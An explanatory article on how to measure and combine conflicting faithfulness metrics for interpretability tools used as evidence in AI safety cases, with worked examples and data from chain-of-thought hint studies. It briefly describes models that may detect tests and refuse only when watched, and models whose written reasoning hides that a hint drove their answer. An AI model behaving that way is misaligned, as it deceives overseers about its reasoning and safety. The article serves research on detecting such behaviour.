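# Combining conflicting faithfulness metrics into one verdict for AI safety cases

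## What a safety case needs from an interpretability tool

An interpretability tool is any method that produces explanations of an AI model. Some tools mark the words in a prompt that led to an answer. Others identify the parts of a neural network that carry out a task. The simplest shows the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Researchers judge these tools by their faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour or computation. They measure it with faithfulness metrics, which are procedures that score an explanation or the tool that produced it.

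There are many faithfulness metrics, and they often disagree about which of two tools is better. A researcher can publish the conflicting scores, but a developer who wants to cite a tool's output as a reason to release a model needs a single verdict on whether the tool is good enough, because the release decision is a yes or a no. Combining the scores into one verdict is partly a technical problem and partly a problem of collective choice, which economists and political theorists have long studied.

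### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other safety-critical industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective, such as keeping risk below a threshold; arguments that the system meets it; evidence for those arguments; and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A board or regulator then uses the case to make a go/no-go decision.

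The inner structure of a safety case has three layers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a model refuses nearly every request for help with weapons during testing, and its developer wants to claim that it will refuse as reliably after release. That claim could be false if the model has learnt to recognise tests and refuses because the prompt looks like one. The developer therefore adds the supporting claim that the model's refusals do not rely on signs that it is under test (feature X). The evidence comes from an attribution tool, which scores each word of a prompt for its influence on the answer. Across a thousand refusals, the words that indicate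 a test score close to zero.

That piece of the safety case lacks a step, though it looks finished. Scores near zero show that the model ignores X only if the tool's scores track what the model uses. Feakins and colleagues find the same kind of gap in a published template for cyber risk, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. In the refusal case, the missing argument is that the tool's explanations are faithful for this sort of claim on this model.

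Interpretability results can enter a safety case in other ways. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* discusses a sketch by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, in which the developer looks inside the model for "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and rolls back to a weaker model if they activate more than a handful of times in deployment. (The literature uses "feature" both for a pattern of internal activity, as here, and for a feature of the input, like X above.) Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find such features, since by definition they almost never activate on ordinary traffic. If the developer has labelled the wrong pattern, its failure to activate is not evidence of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguments of this type, rates their practicality only weak to moderate because a tool may work at too coarse a resolution and miss the reasoning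 that matters.

A correct detection can still be used to support a wrong claim. In an experiment with a medical language model, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports an internal signal of safety concern in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse and in none of 20 harmless ones. The signal was also present in six harmful requests that the model complied with. The tool found something the model represents, but this doesn't establish that the model refuses because of it. Establishing that requires an intervention, so *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) first changes the candidate features to see whether refusal changes, and only then checks whether they look meaningful to a reader.

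### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In its worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should never rely on human judgement. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people perform better with the tool than without it does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the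 nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

In real data too, a tool that agrees better with human readers can score lower on faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared tools on both qualities in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the relevant passages. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention weights (numbers that a model computes internally to decide which words to draw on) agreed with the human marks far better than gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each word), by 0.525 to 0.072. Gradients scored higher on comprehensiveness, a faithfulness metric, by 0.024 to 0.010. Both comprehensiveness scores are low, so neither tool did well, but a reviewer who went by agreement with human readers would have picked the tool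 with the lower one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, complain that the field still rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

### Three formulas and a reversal

The metrics in widest use for single outputs share one idea: change the input in a way the explanation says should matter, or should not, and watch the model. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output under explanation, for instance the probability of refusing prompt *x*. An explanation may be a rationale *R*, a set of words picked out as the important ones. DeYoung and colleagues define two metrics for rationales:

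comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it drops when only the rationale is kept. A better rationale has higher comprehensiveness but lower sufficiency, which confuses many readers.

An explanation may also be an attribution *φ*, a list with one number for each part of the input. Infidelity measures how well those numbers predict the effect of disturbing the input. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, state it, with *I* for a random disturbance and E for the average over many of them:

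infidelity = E[ ( *φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )² ]

The product *φ*·*I* is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. A lower metric value is better, and zero means that the attribution predicts the effect of every tested disturbance exactly.

Now a constructed example. The model refuses a prompt with a score of 0.90. One tool returns rationale R1, another returns R2.

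| Rationale | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

R1 scores as the more faithful explanation on comprehensiveness and R2 does on sufficiency, both by a wide margin. The metrics disagree because they test different things that "rationale" might mean, not because of noise or an arithmetic error.

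This difference matters for the claim about feature X. Without R2, the model still refuses with a score of 0.70, so the remaining words can sustain most of the refusal. If the signs of a test are among those words, R2's excellent sufficiency does not show that the model ignores them. A developer who reported only the 0.05 would mislead the reviewer, even though the number is correct.

DeYoung and colleagues' results contain the same reversal. Gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but worse on sufficiency in five. The gaps in those five are only 0.009 to 0.015, so some might disappear on a rerun. However, Shanklin and colleagues prove that reversals are possible for every pair of the three metrics. Their proof uses an input with four parts and a score of 20, where removing each part by itself lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The attribution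 (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts these changes exactly and has an infidelity of zero, while a rival attribution, (2, 4, 3, 1), has an infidelity of 25.5. Yet when each attribution's two top-scoring parts serve as its rationale, the rival scores better on both sufficiency (13 against 19, where lower is better) and comprehensiveness (15 against 14, where higher is better).

### Circuits and written reasoning

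A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The usual test is whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. Barez and colleagues replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with reference values, then divide the resulting performance by that of the intact model. If the model gets 80% of items right and the circuit alone gets 72%, its sufficiency is 0.9. Higher is better, the reverse of the convention for rationales. A second score, necessity, is the fraction of performance lost when the circuit is switched off. Models often have redundant pathways, so a circuit can be nearly sufficient and still score poorly on necessity because other components take over. Barez and colleagues also advise comparing each result with random sets of components of the same size. Another popular score measures how much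 of the difference between two inputs a circuit can carry across. It divides by a quantity that may be close to zero, so it can give values far above 1 or below 0.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question for written reasoning as whether its steps capture the model's internal decision process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so a common test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The tester asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a wrong option, and keeps the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 40 out of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 explanations acknowledge the hint's influence, the score is 25%. Some answers would have switched anyway if the model's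 output varies from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each question. A model may also mention a hint only to dismiss it, and then follow it. The test covers only the influences testers think to plant, so a good score on hints is not enough to establish a finding about feature X. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

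### Ranking, choice, pass or fail

People who ask for "one verdict" may want any of three things. A benchmark maintainer wants a ranking of tools. A safety team with the budget to run only one tool needs to identify the best one, not rank the rest. A safety case reviewer wants a pass or fail for one tool on one claim. For example, is this attribution tool faithful enough on this model to support the claim that refusals do not depend on X?

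A reviewer can use a ranking to choose the best tool available, but not to decide whether that tool is good enough. On DeYoung and colleagues' dataset of clinical-trial reports, LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a given input, came second of three tools on comprehensiveness. It scored 0.006, while importance scores drawn at random got −0.001. Second place there does not recommend LIME, and even first place would not recommend a tool if all the tools compared were poor. Conversely, several tools may pass for the same claim, and then the reviewer does not need to know which is best.

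A safety case cannot require an interpretability tool to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information; for any tool, there will be inputs on which the explanation does not match the model, and a determined critic will find one. They want criteria that would let researchers call a tool "sufficiently faithful" for a given model, task or region of inputs. This proposal suits safety cases well, because they already state a scope and a claim. A safety case adds a threshold, and with several metrics there may be several thresholds, in which case a tool may meet some and miss others.

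DeYoung and colleagues chose not to combine their separate scores. They call their leaderboard a "results board" and favor no metric, which is sensible for a benchmark. Barez and colleagues want a strong method to do well on all five of their evaluation dimensions, one of which is faithfulness of attribution. A tool that does well on all five is easy to judge. Judging any other tool requires an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several metrics into one ranking, choice or pass/fail verdict.

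### Metrics as voters

Social choice theory studies rules that combine many people's rankings into one. It can be applied to metrics by treating each metric as a voter, each tool as a candidate, and the order in which a metric's scores place the tools as a ballot. In the constructed example, two metrics rank two tools in opposite orders, so a majority vote ends in a tie. The theory's results carry over because they are mathematical results about rankings, regardless of how the rankings were produced. Converting scores to ballots loses information, because a ballot records that R1 came ahead of R2 but not that the scores were 0.60 and 0.20.

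The analogy strains in two places. Metrics have no interests. Much of what people ask of an election is fairness to the voters: everyone counts equally and no ballot goes in the bin. Nobody wrongs a metric by discarding it, and an analyst who finds that two metrics are near-copies has good reason to count them once. A condition from voting theory therefore has force here only if someone can restate the case for it as a point about evidence. (The people who build the tools and pick the metrics do have interests, and can act on them.)

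Metrics are closer to jurors than to voters with different preferences, because a tool either tracks what the model does or fails to, and it matters how often each metric is right. But jurors all consider the same charge, and metrics may not. Shanklin and colleagues argue that asking only for accuracy leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, and that until someone settles the claim, two metrics can be correct about different questions. For example, it is true both that removing R1 weakens the refusal most and that R2 alone very nearly sustains it. The developer has to work out which of these facts the claim about feature X depends on before a vote between them can help.

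## Measuring how far the metrics disagree

When two metrics disagree, they may only rank two nearly equal tools in opposite orders, or one may pass almost everything while the other fails half of it. A developer needs to know which is the case before deciding what to do. Statisticians have long had measures for comparing rankings and for comparing yes/no labels, but it is easy to pick one that hides the problem.

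### Three metrics on the same reasoning

The fullest data come from written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave the hint test described above to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 7 billion to a trillion parameters. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and five types of hint. In a sycophancy hint, someone such as a professor suggests the answer. A consistency hint is a statement that the model gave this answer before. The other three types place the answer in data attached to the question (metadata), in the code that marks it (grader), or in information that the model should not have (unethical).

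In 10,276 runs, the model dropped its original answer and gave the hinted one. Three classifiers then labelled the reasoning from each of these runs as faithful or unfaithful:

- The regex detector searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and passes any reasoning that contains one.
- The pipeline starts with the same detector. Where no pattern matches, three language models vote.
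- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, reads all the reasoning and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

Each classifier serves as a separate faithfulness metric for ranking models whose written reasoning someone might rely on. The regex detector is also the first stage of the pipeline, so the pipeline passes everything the detector passes. Agreement between the two is therefore largely built in and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

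The regex detector labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The table gives each model's rate under each classifier, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Cases | Regex (%) | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4 (2) | 97.6 (2) | 89.9 (1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4 (6) | 94.7 (5) | 84.9 (2) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5 (9) | 71.9 (9) | 81.0 (3) |
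| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2 (3) | 96.0 (3) | 75.3 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6 (4) | 94.8 (4) | 74.8 (5) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5 (5) | 91.2 (6) | 73.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5 (1) | 98.9 (1) | 68.3 (7) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6 (8) | 75.1 (8) | 62.8 (8) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5 (11) | 67.4 (10) | 60.9 (9) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 70.9 (7) | 80.2 (7) | 56.9 (10) |
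| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1 (10) | 66.5 (11) | 56.3 (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5 (12) | 37.1 (12) | 39.7 (12) |
| All | 10,276 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The gap between the pipeline's score and Sonnet's reaches 30.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B. Sonnet's score is the higher one for two models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Young notes that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues gave it 39%, though with different prompts and a different version of the model.

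### Comparing rankings

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet. The pipeline puts Qwen 27 points ahead of OLMo, and Sonnet puts it almost 13 points behind. With about a thousand cases or more for each model, these gaps are too large to be noise. Other reversals mean less. For example, DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-OSS-120B under the pipeline by only a tenth of a point, which is too small a gap to justify preferring it.

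Spearman's correlation summarises how well two whole rankings match. Take the difference *d* between each candidate's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* candidates and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for exactly opposite rankings. The squared rank differences between the pipeline and Sonnet add up to 94, so ρ is 0.67. Qwen and OLMo contribute 36 each, about three quarters of the total. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers only twelve models, and Young gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The regex detector and the pipeline correlate at 0.99, which is expected because they share a first stage.

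Kendall's correlation instead compares models in pairs. It is the number of pairs that both metrics place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs. The pipeline and Sonnet order 51 of them alike and 15 differently, so Kendall's τ is 36/66, or 0.55. This value can't be compared directly with the 0.67, which describes the same data on a different scale.

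Kendall is easier to explain to a board because it converts directly into a probability. For two of these models picked at random, there is a 23% chance that the classifiers disagree about which is more faithful. Spearman squares the differences in rank, so it reacts more to a model whose rank changes a lot. In practice the choice seldom matters. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tried Spearman, Kendall and a weighted version of Kendall on five datasets and found that the choice made little difference to the results.

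The choice of candidates matters more. Both the pipeline and Sonnet rank QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash at the bottom. Without those two, ρ falls from 0.67 to 0.43, even though the other candidates' scores are unchanged. Someone could therefore make two metrics look consistent by adding a few candidates that both score poorly. Reviewers should ask for the correlation among realistic candidates only.

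### Comparing yes/no labels

Young's classifiers also label individual cases, which allows a closer comparison. Raw agreement, the share of cases that both metrics label the same way, is misleading when most cases pass.

Suppose two metrics each fail a random 5% of 1,000 explanations, independently of each other. They will still agree on about 905, nearly all of which pass both. A developer could truthfully report agreement above 90%, even though each metric fails 50 explanations and on average only two or three explanations fail both. Reviewers of a safety case most need to know about the failures, and here the two metrics' failures overlap no more than chance would produce.

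Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that two unrelated metrics with the same pass rates would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the invented example, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0, while perfect agreement would give 1. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 as "fair" and up to 0.60 as "moderate".

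Young reports kappa between the pipeline and Sonnet for each type of hint:

| Hint type | Cases | Pipeline rate (%) | Sonnet rate (%) | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa | Only pipeline passes | Only Sonnet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 50.9 | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
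| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 0.28 | 2,046 | 722 |

(The table omits the regex detector because Young's rates for it by hint type average about 82%, which does not fit the overall 74.4%. His regex rates by model do fit.)

Unethical hints have the highest raw agreement of the five hint types, almost 12 points above metadata hints, but their kappa is slightly lower. Because both classifiers pass most of the unethical cases, chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

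McNemar's test asks a narrower question: does one metric pass more cases than the other, beyond what chance would explain? It ignores every case on which the two agree. If *b* cases pass only under the first metric and *c* only under the second, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On sycophancy hints the pipeline alone passes 883 cases and Sonnet alone passes 2, which gives 877. On grader hints the counts are 313 and 230, which gives 12.7. All five types of hint are significant even at the 0.1% level, so the classifiers do differ in strictness. But the test cannot show how often two metrics disagree. Had the counts been 300 and 300, the statistic would have been zero, with 600 cases in dispute.

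A low kappa needs the same care, because it can have two different causes. On sycophancy hints, the pipeline passes 1,978 cases and Sonnet passes 1,097. Given those totals, kappa could not exceed 0.064 even if the pipeline passed every case that Sonnet passed. The actual kappa is 0.060, so nearly all of the disagreement is a difference in strictness. On grader hints, the totals are close, at 2,281 and 2,198, and kappa could have reached 0.91. It reached 0.42 because the classifiers often pass different cases.

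For grader hints, the classifiers give opposite labels to nearly one in five cases, but their rates differ by only 2.9 points because the errors happen to cancel. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters here therefore holds for the rate but not for individual cases. This disagreement is acceptable for a developer who wants to cite an average, but not for one who wants to rely on the label of a particular piece of reasoning.

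Young traces the difference in strictness to what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The regex detector passes this response because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet fails it because the text presents the hint as incidental. Young calls both readings defensible. Sonnet's has some support, since the model's answer moved to the hint in every case in the dataset, which makes any claim of reaching it independently suspect. Still, Sonnet judged only the text, and Young had no human labels to check any of the classifiers against.

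### Other kinds of explanation

Attribution tools have many more metrics, and some of those agree well. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 such tools on eight datasets and four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, and compares the rankings from nine faithfulness metrics. Five of the nine correlate strongly with one another. These include a version of sufficiency and two metrics that remove parts of the input in order of importance and track the model's score. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlates with those five at around 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh correlates with only one other metric, and weakly.

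The last two, monotonicity and a noise-based version of infidelity, correlate with none of the other metrics. Monotonicity gives each explanation a 0 or a 1, and it gave 0 most of the time because the slightest noise in the model's score makes an explanation fail. Infidelity gave near-identical values to every tool except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues judge both metrics unsuitable for this setting. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a metric fails to distinguish between the tools, which is a weaker finding than that it ranks them differently.

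The study also tested whether the differences in rank were statistically significant, which few studies of this kind do. Many were not, and on several metrics even tools with widely separated average ranks were statistically indistinguishable. If two metrics rank such tools in opposite orders, the disagreement should not trouble a reviewer.

The strong correlations also call for caution because all five metrics disturb the input in much the same way. They replace parts of it with the same neutral values, so a flaw in the replacement would affect them all. Strong correlations also don't rule out reversals like the ones DeYoung and colleagues found between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because a correlation over 13 tools of very mixed quality can stay high while similar tools swap ranks.

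The metrics disagree much more on explanations in ordinary prose. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four language models justify answers in a few sentences and scored the justifications with two published metrics. The first is an edit test, in which the model edits its own explanation to support a different answer and then, in a fresh session, answers the question given the edited text. The explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. The second metric averages three checks, one of them a similar rewriting test.

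On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two metrics gave opposite labels to 48.3% of the explanations. Over all six datasets the figure was 50.4%. A coin flip would disagree with any metric half the time. Dhaini and colleagues do not report how many explanations passed both metrics and how many failed both, so their counts give only an upper bound on kappa. Of the 1,240 explanations on ECQA, 417 passed only the composite and 182 passed only the edit test. Kappa for the pooled data therefore cannot exceed 0.07, however the remaining 641 are divided. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, the upper bound is higher, at 0.29.

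Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of cut-off. The composite produces a continuous score with no natural boundary, so to get a yes/no label Dhaini and colleagues passed explanations at or above the 75th percentile for each dataset and model. This should have passed roughly the top quarter, but for Llama-70B on ECQA at least 42% passed, presumably because many scores tied at the boundary. A different cut-off would change the rate of disagreement, but it is hard to say by how much.

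Averaging over models also hides the fact that the stricter metric can differ from model to model. On a sarcasm dataset, an average of 42 explanations pass only the composite and 50 pass only the edit test, so the two metrics look about equally strict. But the edit test passes more explanations for Llama-8B, where the counts are 16 and 83, and the composite passes more for Mistral-7B, where they are 83 and 5.

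The disagreement also had consequences. When Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to select the explanations that went into a prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 0.057 with the composite and by 0.405 with the edit test, compared with a random selection. (Accuracy is not faithfulness, but a team that had picked its metric without much thought would have got a very different system.)

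### Earlier studies

Barr and colleagues had already found little consensus among metrics in 2023, which they called a wake-up call. They compared three metrics on tabular data using 13 candidates: three attribution tools, each with four choices of baseline (the reference input that stands for missing information), plus random explanations.

Barr and colleagues report less disagreement in their appendix. Two of the metrics perturb the input, and they picked the same top three candidates in the same order on all five datasets. The metric that disagreed measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the other sets. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance doesn't account for faithfulness, so if most of the candidates are poor, this metric will probably favour a poor one. A developer who needed only the best candidate would have faced no conflict between the two perturbation metrics,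 but their agreement does not make both of them sound. When Barr and colleagues scrambled a growing share of correct explanations, only one of the two metrics' scores got steadily worse.

Their most useful result concerns a single metric. It perturbs the *k* features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's prediction moves. The tester has to choose *k*, and no theory says how. On a dataset for detecting spam, with 57 features, the winner changed twice:

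| Number of perturbed features | Top-ranked baseline |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 | Examples from the opposite class |
| 12 to 41 | A sample of the training data |
| Above 41 | The median of each feature |

The model, the tool and the metric stayed the same throughout. The type of noise also affected the ranking. At one fixed *k*, with Gaussian noise, random explanations ranked above one of the real candidates.

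*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger benchmark, LATEC, which covers 17 tools and 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). The study tested whether the metrics' ranks for a given tool vary less than random ranks would. On images, they did in a large majority of cases for a few tools, such as Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including Occlusion, the tool that Saifullah and colleagues recommend above all others. An attention-based tool ranked first of 17 on images under three faithfulness metrics and last under another. When ranks differ this much, a tool's average rank is close to hardly any of the ranks that the individual metrics gave it.

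Metrics with similar mechanisms often rank tools alike, but not reliably. Pixel flipping and deletion both remove the most important features and replace them with a fixed value, and in Klein and colleagues' published ranks for 14 tools on point clouds, their rankings correlate at 0.75. Sufficiency works differently. In this benchmark it measures whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction, and its ranking correlates with that of pixel flipping at −0.75. But ROAD also removes the most important features, replacing them with noise instead of a fixed value, and its ranking correlates with that of pixel flipping at −0.26. Similar mechanisms are therefore a reason to check whether two metrics duplicate each other, but they don't establish that the metrics do.

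### What to record before combining anything

An aggregation rule discards information that nobody can recover afterwards, so the developer should keep the full ranking from every metric, along with the underlying scores, the number of cases and some indication of which differences are larger than noise. A list of winners is not enough, because different voting rules pick different winners from Young's table and need all the ranks to do so. For yes/no labels, the developer should record four counts for every pair of metrics: cases where both pass, both fail, only the first passes and only the second passes. These counts are enough to calculate pass rates, kappa and McNemar's test.

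Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single rate. This is better, but a range for each model would not show that Qwen and OLMo swap ranks, or that most of the disagreement comes from two types of hint. Reports should also break agreement down by subgroup, choosing subgroups that match the claim in the safety case. If a developer relies on written reasoning to reveal when a model defers to its user, the relevant kappa is the 0.06 for sycophancy hints rather than the overall 0.28, because 59% of the cases behind the overall figure involve grader or unethical hints.

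The record should also state each metric's settings and how changing them affects the results. For a language model that acts as judge, the settings include its version and the full prompt. Sometimes a change makes little difference. Saifullah and colleagues got very similar rankings on two of their metrics whether they perturbed 20%, 40% or 60% of the input. Where the winner does change, the record should give the values at which it changes, as Barr and colleagues do for *k*, because a developer who can set *k* after seeing the results can pick the winner. Expense is rarely a good reason to skip this work, since Sonnet labelled all of Young's 10,276 cases for $48.99.

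## Finding the source of the disagreement

A developer needs to know why two metrics disagree, not just by how much, before deciding whether to average them, choose one or report both. Shanklin and colleagues use ideas from social science measurement theory to distinguish three sources of disagreement.

Researchers may mean different things by "faithfulness". One may call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, and another if removing the words it picks out lowers the model's score. They disagree about which facts count as evidence, so more measurement won't resolve the disagreement. The safety case has to state which concept it uses and justify that choice.

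Conflicting metrics may instead share a concept of faithfulness that is not fully specified. Everyone might agree that an explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, yet "these words matter" can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A specification defines what readers should take the explanation to claim, which comparisons test that claim and how to summarise the results. To choose between specifications, the developer has to know what the explanation is for.

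Or two metrics may be imperfect indicators of the same specification, as when two testers estimate one average from different random samples. Larger samples, checks against known answers, and averaging can all help. If two runs of a metric give 0.58 and 0.62 and their errors are independent, 0.60 is usually a better estimate than either.

Averaging scores for two different claims can hide the disagreement between them. In the constructed example of the refused prompt, R1 had the better comprehensiveness (0.60 against 0.20) and R2 the better sufficiency (0.05 against 0.40, where lower is better). If we reverse the sign of sufficiency and take the mean, R1 gets 0.10 and R2 gets 0.075, so two wide gaps become a near tie. The score for the full prompt cancels out, which leaves half the difference between the score with the rationale alone and the score with everything else alone. That number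 might be useful for some purposes, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether the refusal depends on the rationale or whether the rationale is enough to cause it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that differences in specification best explain the disagreements among the metrics they study. Noise cannot account for their four-part example, because the metrics reverse even though every score is exact. Their case against rival concepts is weaker because, although they point out that all the metrics they analyse judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs, they admitted only metrics of that kind, so a metric built on another concept could not have appeared. This problem doesn't affect their separate argument that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that a list of highlighted words is not yet one.

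The idea has a precedent. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described heat-maps over a text as claims about which parts matter more, which a tester can then try to refute. In a second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied systems in which one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. Researchers accepted the selected words as faithful because the predictor saw nothing else. But when Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves, it generally recovered the system's decision more often than chance. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, against 25% for guessing. The selection may therefore have carried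 the answer in its pattern, which no reader would expect. (The result doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern.)

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a person could attach to one highlight, including that the highlighted text supports the decision, that it is enough to reach the decision, and that it contains everything that informed the decision. They want builders to work out what readers will assume and then design the system so that those assumptions are true. This is easier for a safety case because its claims are already in writing.

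### What goes into a metric

To compare specifications, Shanklin and colleagues write every metric in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(*e*) = *A* [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here *e* is the explanation. The comparison distribution ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. For each comparison ω, the assessment rule ℓ turns the model's two scores into a mark, and higher marks are better for the explanation. The aggregation *A* combines the marks into one number within a single metric, before anyone combines that metric with others.

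A few conditions keep the components separate. The tester may not query the model again to pick convenient comparisons, and the mark may depend on the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs. If marks are single numbers, raising one must never lower the total. The explanation must be used in choosing the comparisons or in marking them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics this way, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does.

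The components are visible in their four-part input, which has a score of 20. The table shows three metrics for the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) and its rival (2, 4, 3, 1), with signs set so that higher is always better.

| Metric | Comparisons | Mark | Aggregation | (12, 3, 2, 1) | (2, 4, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Remove each part in turn | Minus the squared error in the predicted change | Mean of four | 0 | −25.5 |
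| Comprehensiveness | Remove the two top-ranked parts | Fall in score | None needed | 14 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the two top-ranked parts | Minus the fall in score | None needed | −19 | −13 |

The rival attribution implies that removing the first part will lower the score by 2 points, but it lowers it by 12, a squared error of 100. The other three squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 25.5. The other two metrics use only how the attribution ranks the parts. The rival does better on sufficiency because parts 2 and 3 alone score 7 out of 20, while parts 1 and 2 alone score 1.

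Infidelity's altered inputs each have three parts left and those of the other two metrics have two, so infidelity shares only the original input with them. When parts interact, an attribution can perfectly describe the effect of removing any single part and still mislead about removing a pair. This happens because a heat-map treats the contributions of different parts as independent, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified in their earlier paper.

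### Three families

The eight metrics fall into three families, according to what each requires of the model.

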